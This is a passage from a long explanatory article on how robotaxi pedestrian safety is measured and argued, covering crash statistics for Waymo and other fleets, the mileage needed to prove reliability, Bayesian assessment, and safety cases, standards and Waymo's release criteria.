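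Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries. It also cites its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, but results from reconstructed crashes can't substitute for a death rate measured on the road.

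Future death counts will also depend on which crashes are included. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo car in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include such a crash if its analysis covered Dallas.

Waymo reports pedestrian crashes separately from cyclist and motorcyclist crashes, but doesn't break them down by age. The girl hit in Santa Monica in January 2026 reported minor injuries, so by Waymo's definitions her crash should be one of the seven. Waymo publishes no human benchmark for children, so nobody can judge whether one injured child is few or many. Even with a benchmark, seven crashes would be too few to divide by age. The 93% reduction may hold for children, but detectors miss children more often than adults, which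 is a reason not to assume it does.

### Other companies' fleets

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Cruise's and Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise had significantly more over about three-quarters of a million. These early counts include minor crashes and are weak evidence about injuries to pedestrians, but they show why one company's safety record can't be used to judge another's.

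Tesla has disclosed far fewer miles. In July 2026 its head of AI said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every injury, the distance is too short to tell us much about pedestrian safety. Average human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about a seven-in-eight chance of driving that far without injuring a pedestrian.

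Later news about Tesla is less favourable but no easier to interpret. Its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla's July mileage predates that service, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, argues from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Part of that analysis covers Tesla's supervised system, which needs an attentive human driver, so that part is poor evidence about driverless cars.

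Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, doesn't publish its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts ten Zoox crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, but nobody can calculate Zoox's crash rate without the mileage. Baidu and the other Chinese operators run large fleets that aren't subject to American reporting rules. None of these studies covers those fleets, so there is no comparable basis for judging how safe they are around pedestrians.

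Operators in the United States must report their crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They also concluded that their own method, in which three people read every crash report, is unsustainable as the fleets grow.

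## How many miles does it take to prove a number of nines?

A fleet can drive millions of miles without killing anyone and still be no safer than human drivers. At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers have about a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death. An operator that claims eight nines per mile therefore has to show that its record without a death is too long to attribute to luck.

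### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

A car with a failure rate of p per mile has a probability of e<sup>−pn</sup> of driving n miles without a failure. If a car does drive that far without one, and this probability is at most 5%, statisticians claim 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p. Setting e<sup>−pn</sup> to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or 2.996, so after n miles without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, it becomes 0.7.

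Proving six nines per mile takes 3 million miles without a failure. Each extra nine takes ten times as many miles, so proving eight takes 300 million. The fleet has to drive without a failure for the distance over which drivers at the benchmark rate would average three failures.

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research organisation. They used the 2013 US road death toll of 32,719, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million failure-free miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. The required distance has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026)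 puts the US death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which corresponds to between 214 million and 272 million miles.

RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths. The same test takes 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but its cars had already been in at least two fatal crashes.

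### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

A record with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't measure it. Researchers can measure the rate only by observing failures, and their estimate gets more precise as they observe more. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin takes 96 failures. If a fleet had the same death rate per mile as human drivers, it would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died.

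Proving that a fleet is safer than people takes longer still if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring an equally dangerous fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the required distance n is about 11 billion miles. Because the difference H − λ is squared, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

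| Miles needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement on it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo has now driven more miles than any figure in the injury and crash columns. At 4 million miles a week, it would need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles listed for deaths, compared with about 500 years for RAND's 100 cars.

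Larger improvements take far fewer miles to prove. An exact version of the calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a fleet that causes half as many deaths as human drivers, which is close to Koopman's estimate that a clear comparison takes 2 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Waymo's miles are consistent with this, because the company drove nearly all of them after it began carrying passengers. If its cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would have died for every 275 million miles driven.

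### What seven crashes can show

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number of crashes over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is m, the chance of exactly k crashes is e<sup>−m</sup>m<sup>k</sup>/k!. Statisticians use this formula to find which averages could plausibly have produced an observed count.

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The 95% range for the true average over the same distance is 2.8 to 14.4 crashes, because there would be only a 2.5% chance of seven or more if the average were 2.8, and a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer if it were 14.4. Human drivers would have had 93 such crashes by Waymo's benchmark, so the 95% range for the reduction is 84% to 97%.

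The table applies the same method to other outcomes and treats the human figures as exact. The last row assumes that Waymo's cars have been in only the two known fatal crashes, compared with six expected at the IIHS study's rate for human drivers.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 84% to 97% fewer |
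| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| A death (assumed count) | 2 | 6 | 96% fewer to about 20% more |

The two deaths are a third of the number expected at the human rate, but the range of uncertainty still includes a fleet somewhat deadlier than human drivers. Waymo counted three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. If all three were fatal, the range would extend to a fleet nearly 50% deadlier than human drivers.

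Waymo has shown that treating the human crash rate as exact hides little uncertainty, although Kalra and Paddock warned that a single year's crashes only estimate the true rate. Waymo took 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles of its own driving and varied the number of human miles in the comparison. Above 100 million human miles, the uncertainty range barely changed, because nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's small number of crashes.

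Errors in the benchmark are a bigger problem, and more miles don't reduce them. If the benchmark were about 23 crashes, as in the IIHS study, instead of 93, the range for Waymo's seven crashes would be 37% to 88% fewer.

### Why the same miles show little about children

Waymo's data don't include ages, so any calculation for children has to be hypothetical. Suppose children were 10% of the 93 pedestrians whom human drivers would have injured, or about nine, and two of the seven injured in crashes with Waymo's vehicles. The 95% range would then be 22% to 97% fewer injured children than with human drivers.

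NHTSA's counts suggest a lower share, at least for deaths. Children aged 14 or under make up less than 3% of the pedestrians killed. Their share of injuries may be quite different, and the last row of the table shows how much the answer depends on that share.

| Assumed share of expected injuries | Children expected | Children injured (assumed) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 | 1 | 40% to over 99% fewer |
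| 10% | 9.3 | 2 | 22% to 97% fewer |
| 10% | 9.3 | 4 | 88% fewer to 10% more |
| 2.6% | 2.4 | 1 | 99% fewer to more than double |

A girl was hit in Santa Monica, so the true number of injured children is probably at least one. If children really were only 2.6% of expected injuries, even a record with no injured children would be too short to show that Waymo's cars were safer for children than human drivers were.

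US drivers kill about one child pedestrian per 19 billion miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 57 billion miles without killing one to show that it was no worse, which would take about 275 years at 4 million miles a week.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years for the first failure, and they would learn very little about the failure rate from just one.

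Engineers normally fix each bug they find, so Butler and Finelli also tested whether projecting the falling failure rate forwards could shorten the testing. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

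t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean period as long as the first is therefore one half. The formula also applies to miles. After 100 million miles without a death, such an observer should give even odds that the next 100 million will also be free of deaths, and only a one-in-11 chance that the next billion will be.

The two later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. They objected that engineers could not show that they had met such a requirement, not that it was excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

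By the rule of three, proving that a vehicle meets aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A robotaxi fleet that covers 4 million miles a week at an average of 20 miles an hour drives about 10 million hours a year, so it would need nearly 300 years. Counting crashes is therefore not a practical way to confirm an operator's claim that its cars meet that standard.

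### What earlier evidence buys

The rule of three takes no account of anything engineers knew before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini argued that confidence in very high reliability has to rest largely on such knowledge. An observer who expects a million hours of failure-free running after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have expected it before the test began.

Bayesian statistics combines earlier beliefs with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only three inputs. These are a safety goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers; a probability θ that the car met the goal before road testing;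 and a floor, the lowest failure rate that current vehicles could achieve. Many sets of beliefs fit these inputs, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the car.

For a car that has driven n miles without a death, the confidence that its death rate is below a limit p, which must be higher than ε, is at least:

θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>]

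In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just worse than p, where it is hardest to detect. The first car is more likely than the second to have a clean record, so each clean mile raises confidence.

The distances below are those needed for 95% confidence when p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is one hundredth of that rate. Zhao and colleagues give the first and third, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

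| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the car even odds of being safe enough needs almost the same distance as RAND calculated. If she starts at 90% confidence, the distance falls by three-quarters, but those miles only raise her confidence to 95%. Her conclusion then depends mainly on whatever justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with simulation, checks on simple backup systems that don't depend on machine learning, and data on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. Few driverless systems have a long enough history to supply that data.

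The Bayesian 95% also means something different from the 95% in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. It is the probability that this fleet is safe, given the assessor's beliefs, whereas the RAND test limits the chance that a dangerous fleet passes.

Under the same assumptions and with 90% initial confidence, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method assumes the worst case, which for a record that includes a death is that a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect. A death is therefore strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal. Much of the increase comes from the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues allowed, one in 10<sup>15</sup> miles. If the lowest rate were one in 100 billion miles, the requirement would be about 700 million miles.

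No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. Earlier evidence can shorten road testing but not replace it, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found the same for every other method of reducing road testing that it reviewed. The paper also found no general agreement on how much testing a car needs. It quotes a draft of ISO 5083 suggesting that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much real-world testing as today's driver-assistance systems. A statistically derived test distance for such cars would be too long to drive.

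### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but robotaxi companies change their software often. Under *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles count as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) extends his doubts about software updates to every change in the car's surroundings.

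Taken literally, this would mean that no operator could ever prove a low death rate, because each version would start from zero. Discarding all the old miles is too strict if most of the system is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The extra miles that version B needs depend on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

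- If she is certain, B needs no miles of its own.
- If she is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

At 4 million miles a week, driving those last two distances takes about five weeks and ten months, respectively. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would therefore need to be more than 99% sure that each release is no worse than the one before.

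A record of successful releases can't easily justify that much confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 successful releases, that is 98%, which is less than two nines. They add that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, since it may introduce a much worse fault than the one it was meant to remove. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that redesigning a car after a fatal crash could also make the existing data on deaths obsolete.

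Waymo replies that it screens every release before use, which would give the observer in that formula more evidence than a list of past successes. Large changes in safety also show up quickly. The table uses human drivers' rates in Waymo's cities to show how far one version has to drive without a given event before the rule of three excludes a rate as high as theirs. It assumes that the whole fleet runs the same version.

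| Event | Human drivers, one per | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 265,000 miles | 0.8 million | 1 to 2 days |
| Crash with an injured pedestrian | 2.9 million miles | 9 million | about 2 weeks |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 4.8 million miles | 14 million | under 4 weeks |
| Fatal crash | 45 million miles | 135 million | about 8 months |

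Waymo could therefore tell within weeks from injuries, but not from deaths, that a release was as dangerous as human drivers. The reply is convincing for common harms, but for rare ones it depends on the screening and on the assumption that a release that doesn't injure more people won't kill more people.

After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a statistically significant difference that supports its argument about large effects. But serious injuries are still too rare to judge from so few miles in a new city. A typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over that distance, and a 30% chance of having none, so a clean record for serious injuries would have shown very little.

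Results can also differ a lot between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

Insurers' standard method for estimating a city's crash rate combines the city's own record with the average across all cities, giving the local record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four urban areas over 116 million miles. The local records got weights of only 12% to 46%, so more than half of each estimate came from the average. For a city with no local miles, the whole estimate would come from the average.

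### Clusters and catastrophes

The Poisson calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. But cars that share software and remote staff can fail together, as when many of Waymo's cars stopped at once during the San Francisco power cut.

Suppose each fleet-wide fault causes a burst of ten crashes. A clean record of n miles then limits the rate of bursts to 3/n, but the crash rate could be as high as 30/n. Seven crashes from one bad release would also be much weaker evidence about the long-run rate than seven unrelated crashes, because they amount to a single event. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. In its method, the assessor must also state how confident she is that one failure makes the next more likely, or less likely.

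The extreme case is a single event that kills many people, such as a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock mention as a new risk that driverless cars could bring. Suppose an attack on a fleet would kill 100 people. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without one, which by the rule of three limits the rate to about one attack in 90 million miles. At that limit, attacks would kill 110 people per 100 million miles, about 100 times the death rate on American roads today. Nobody thinks the danger is that high, but that judgment comes from knowing about the cars' security rather than from the miles driven.

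## How is safety argued before the miles exist?

An operator has no driverless miles in a new city before launch, or on a new software release before installation, so it must justify those decisions another way. It usually does so with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, notes that other industries adopted safety cases long before driverless cars, often after disasters.

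### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this car can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver and without unreasonable risk". It divides this claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test report. It also states the assumptions the claims depend on.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company must explain how each piece of evidence helps to show that the remaining risk is reasonable, not just collect test reports. The paper separates the argument that the company has controlled the hazards from the argument that its evidence deserves trust. For example, successful braking tests with a mannequin support the first argument, while proof that the mannequin looks like a child to the car's sensors supports the second.

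### A safety case for a school street

Suppose an operator wants to show that its robotaxis are safe near a primary school at drop-off time. It limits the claim to one school, weekday mornings from 8:00 to 8:45, daylight, dry roads and one version of the software. A much simplified safety case might look like this, with invented test results:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Number | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
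| The car recognises drop-off time | School calendar and driving logs | Share of mornings recognised | What to do on unscheduled days |
| It detects children in time | Recordings with children labelled by age | Miss rate at each distance | Which poses and hiding places to include |
| It approaches slowly enough to stop for a hidden child | Speed logs | At most 14 mph | How close a child might step out |
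| It brakes promptly when a child appears | 300 track runs without a collision | Collision rate below 1% | Whether a mannequin is realistic enough |
| After any collision it stays still and summons help | Drills with remote staff | Seconds until the emergency call | How fast is fast enough |

The 14 mph comes from the earlier stopping-distance example, in which a child steps out 5 metres ahead. That distance is a judgement about which children the car must be able to stop for. At 3 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 10 mph. The 14 mph also depends on the road being dry. If the car braked at 5 m/s² instead of 7, the limit for a child 5 metres ahead would be just under 13 mph.

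By the rule of three, 300 test runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the car hits fewer than 1% of children who step out in this way. The expected harm also depends on how often children step out. If the operator's whole fleet passes schools 100,000 times a week at drop-off time, and a child steps out in one pass in 10,000, this happens 10 times a week. The test results would then be consistent with up to one collision every ten weeks. The operator would need about 1,560 such runs to rule out more than one collision a year with the same confidence.

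Somebody still has to decide whether one low-speed collision a year with a child is acceptable. Whoever writes the safety case also needs to look for facts that would undermine it. For instance, if a power cut delayed the school's opening until 10:00, a car that relied on the calendar would not predict the children's later arrival.

### What the standards require

The top claim in most safety cases for cars is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the developer has to work out what society accepts. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that usefulness is part of that judgement, because extreme caution would sacrifice the mobility a car is supposed to provide.

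ISO 21448 makes the idea testable by defining an acceptance criterion, the condition that represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target, the value that shows the criterion has been met. On the school street, the criterion could be "no more than one collision a year" and the target could be 1,560 runs without a collision.

Four standards cover different parts of the work:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. Developers must identify the hazards that faults could cause and assign each an ASIL.
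- ISO 21448 deals with harm from a car that has no fault. Developers must test the dangerous situations they know about and search for those they don't.
- UL 4600 deals with the safety case itself. Developers must argue that the whole system is acceptably safe throughout its life, and assessors can use the standard's criteria to judge the argument.
- ISO/TS 5083 deals with automated driving systems from design to use on the road. Developers must define risk acceptance criteria, derive safety requirements from them, check the design against those requirements and monitor the cars in service.

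UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a safety argument but no process for building one, as Loba and colleagues note. It also contains no driving test. When it came out in 2020, Koopman, whose company helped write it, said "We're not standardizing the product," according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to its checklists.

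ISO (2025) published TS 5083 in April 2025 to replace a technical report from 2020. It includes an annex on artificial intelligence and an example of a numerical risk criterion. It exempts systems already in operation or under development, including the robotaxis then on the road. By December 2025 ISO had marked it for revision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using the two documents together. A developer that follows all four standards still has to choose its own maximum crash rate.

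### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. The sections below cover the four that concern collisions and the people most at risk, and the table summarises the other eight.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Possible causes of each hazard, rated by likelihood and worst plausible harm |
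| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed an explicit check |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and violation rates for traffic laws |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
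| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for resolving serious ones |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

Waymo's managers weigh the results on each criterion together. No criterion takes priority, and they don't add the results into one score, although a single serious event can block a release.

These reviews have not prevented every fleet-wide problem. Cars blocked San Francisco intersections during the December 2025 power cut, and cars have also illegally passed school buses. The criteria on impeded progress and the rules of the road cover these failures, so either the tests missed the situations or the company accepted the risk.

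### Collision avoidance testing

For this criterion, Waymo compares its software with the attentive-driver model in simulated conflicts that other road users start. The result depends heavily on which conflicts are in the library. Before its driverless launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for how the new areas differed.

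Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco as in Chandler, and were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 people within ten seconds. Engineers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. Waymo's software met the standard in the final evaluation, which had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

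Waymo then checked the library against 419 simulated collisions that could have happened if safety drivers had not taken over during road tests. The library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the check showed that a library of thousands can have large gaps. Kusano and colleagues report no second batch of events to test whether the additions closed them.

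The simulator also has to be accurate. Before each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track, using the same software and soft mannequins. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and usually places the car level with or ahead of its real position. Any errors should therefore make the software look worse than it is. But staff can't safely stage a high-speed crash between two cars, so this check covers only collisions with soft targets.

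Simulated collision counts can require interpretation. One Waymo release had more collisions than its predecessor in a group of simulated scenarios with pedestrians crossing. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new version braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, because the software still met the standard. Waymo may have been right, but an outsider who saw only the collision count would have concluded that the new version was less cautious.

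### Predicted collision risk

Collision avoidance testing doesn't yield a crash rate, so Waymo has a separate criterion for which it predicts collisions per million miles at each severity level and compares them with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions with simulated ones, including simulations of what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over. Waymo also considers how certain the difference from the benchmark is and whether the new release does better than earlier ones.

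Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to calculate such a risk by multiplying exposure, chance of a crash and harm for each scenario, then adding up the results. Exposure can come from recordings of everyday driving, and the chance of a crash from simulation. Any scenario missing from the list counts as zero risk, so an incomplete list makes the total too low.

Simulation results also depend on how the simulated road users behave. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that some simulated collisions might not have happened on the road, because the other person could have reacted differently. The simulation might also have missed collisions that would have happened on the road, for instance if the other driver had been distracted.

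*AETHER* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. It ran four research driving programs through the same scenes twice, for 656 paired runs. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did in one version, and could react to it in the other. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the test car's fault by 0.28 per run. In the replayed version, nearly all such collisions between vehicles were rear-end crashes, and few followed hard braking by the test car. Collisions that were the test car's fault rose by 0.04 per run, which could be chance. These programs are not commercial robotaxis, but the result shows that a predicted crash rate means little without knowing how the simulated traffic behaves.

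Researchers can also test whether simulated crashes resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which models how drivers form an intention, notice danger and respond. Its crashes matched the stages of real ones more closely than those from competing methods. That makes them better for testing, but researchers can't use realistic crashes alone to estimate how often a particular robotaxi will crash.

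### Vulnerable road users and severe crashes

Waymo separately reviews how its cars behave near vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Staff collect notable events involving these groups from all the other criteria, look for clusters and consider how often the cars meet such people. They then judge whether the cars meet targets that depend on where they will operate. This can reveal a pattern too weak to notice in any one test.

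The published criterion has no separate category for children. A software release that does well with adults but poorly with children could therefore meet every stated requirement and pass, unless reviewers noticed the pattern. Collision avoidance testing uses a lower serious-injury threshold for children, but that affects how Waymo counts simulated impacts and doesn't ensure that the software performs equally well for both groups.

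The high-severity criterion concerns situations that could badly injure someone, including those the robotaxi itself causes. Waymo asks whether its tests cover the foreseeable situations, how the software performs in them and how often new kinds still appear. A falling discovery rate is reassuring, but it may mean either that the engineers have found nearly everything or that the remaining dangers are each so rare that another month of driving is unlikely to reveal one. Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise would produce many new discoveries and few repeats over a long enough test, but a short test could reveal few surprises.

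### Criteria without published targets

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets for any of the twelve criteria. They say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on what to measure. That order makes sense because companies calculate crash rates differently, and the acceptable number of stranded cars depends on the size of the fleet. If a common target were set too hastily, companies could also benefit from choosing favourable definitions.

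This is a good reason to delay an industry-wide minimum, but a weak reason to withhold Waymo's own targets. The company already sets them before each evaluation, so it could publish them with their definitions and let others argue about whether they are strict enough. Kusano and colleagues did this for the injury thresholds in collision avoidance testing, so outsiders can see that the threshold is higher for adult pedestrians than for people in cars.

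Setting targets in advance also prevents managers from lowering the standard after seeing a disappointing result. But outsiders can't confirm that the standard stayed the same if they never see the targets. For now, the public can learn from the twelve criteria what Waymo examines, but not how safe a car must be to pass.

### Checking predictions and releasing in stages

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes crash data from the road as a check on predictions made before release. Suppose the company predicts 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for a new version. Over 4 million miles, about a week's driving for the whole fleet, it would expect 2.8 injury crashes. If the prediction were right, there would be seven or more only about 2% of the time, so that many would be strong evidence that the prediction was too low.

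Waymo publishes its crash record, but *Safe to Deploy* gives no predicted rates to compare it with, so readers can't use the record to check whether Waymo's forecasts were accurate. This matters most when the company uses the same methods to approve a launch in a city with snow.

While the evidence accumulates, an operator can limit the harm from a bad prediction by releasing in stages. Waymo has long done this with safety drivers. By September 2020, it had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, of which only 74,000 were driverless, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. When its managers approve a release, they can now also exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, install the software on part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where they are less certain of the car's performance.

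A faulty software release that injured a pedestrian every 4 million miles, about ten times Waymo's recorded rate, would injure about one person a week if it ran on the whole fleet. If it ran on 5% of the cars, it would injure one about every 20 weeks. In both cases the first injury would come after 4 million miles on average, so a small rollout doesn't reduce the number of injuries needed to detect the fault.

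A staged release does give engineers more time. If they need two weeks to trace the problem after the first injury, the full fleet would drive another 8 million miles and injure about two more people. The smaller group would drive 400,000 miles, with about a one-in-ten chance of another injury. A staged release works better still when staff watch for warning signs that occur more often than injuries, such as near misses, and stop the release before anyone is hurt.

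### Who judges the case?

The main objection to safety cases is that the company that wants to release the car also writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson for the concern that authors may include only favourable evidence. A company under pressure to expand can do this without lying, by looking harder for evidence that supports a launch than for evidence against it.

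At Waymo, the owner of each test method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This makes it harder for one engineer to push a release through. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and the same board approves both the targets and the release.

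Companies usually respond with outside assessments. TÜV SÜD has reviewed three Waymo programmes: its work with emergency responders (Waymo, 2024), its safety case programme and its remote assistance (both Waymo, 2025). For the safety case, auditors read policies and interviewed staff to see whether the policies were followed consistently. They also compared the programme with an international standard for assurance arguments and with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The remote-assistance audit covered training and daily practice, and included a site visit of several days.

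These audits provide evidence that Waymo follows its procedures. According to the announcement, though, TÜV SÜD audited the processes for managing and assessing the safety case, not whether the cars are safe enough. On the school street, such an audit could confirm that the operator recorded its reason for choosing 5 metres and kept the reports from all 300 track runs, but not that 5 metres is close enough to protect the children.

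An assessor would need more access and authority to answer that. Loba and colleagues, one of whom works for TÜV SÜD, want companies to write down the background knowledge their engineers take for granted, so that outsiders can challenge the argument. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an approval process in which authorities examine the evidence and make spot checks. At the school, an assessor could put the mannequin 3 metres ahead of the car without warning the operator.

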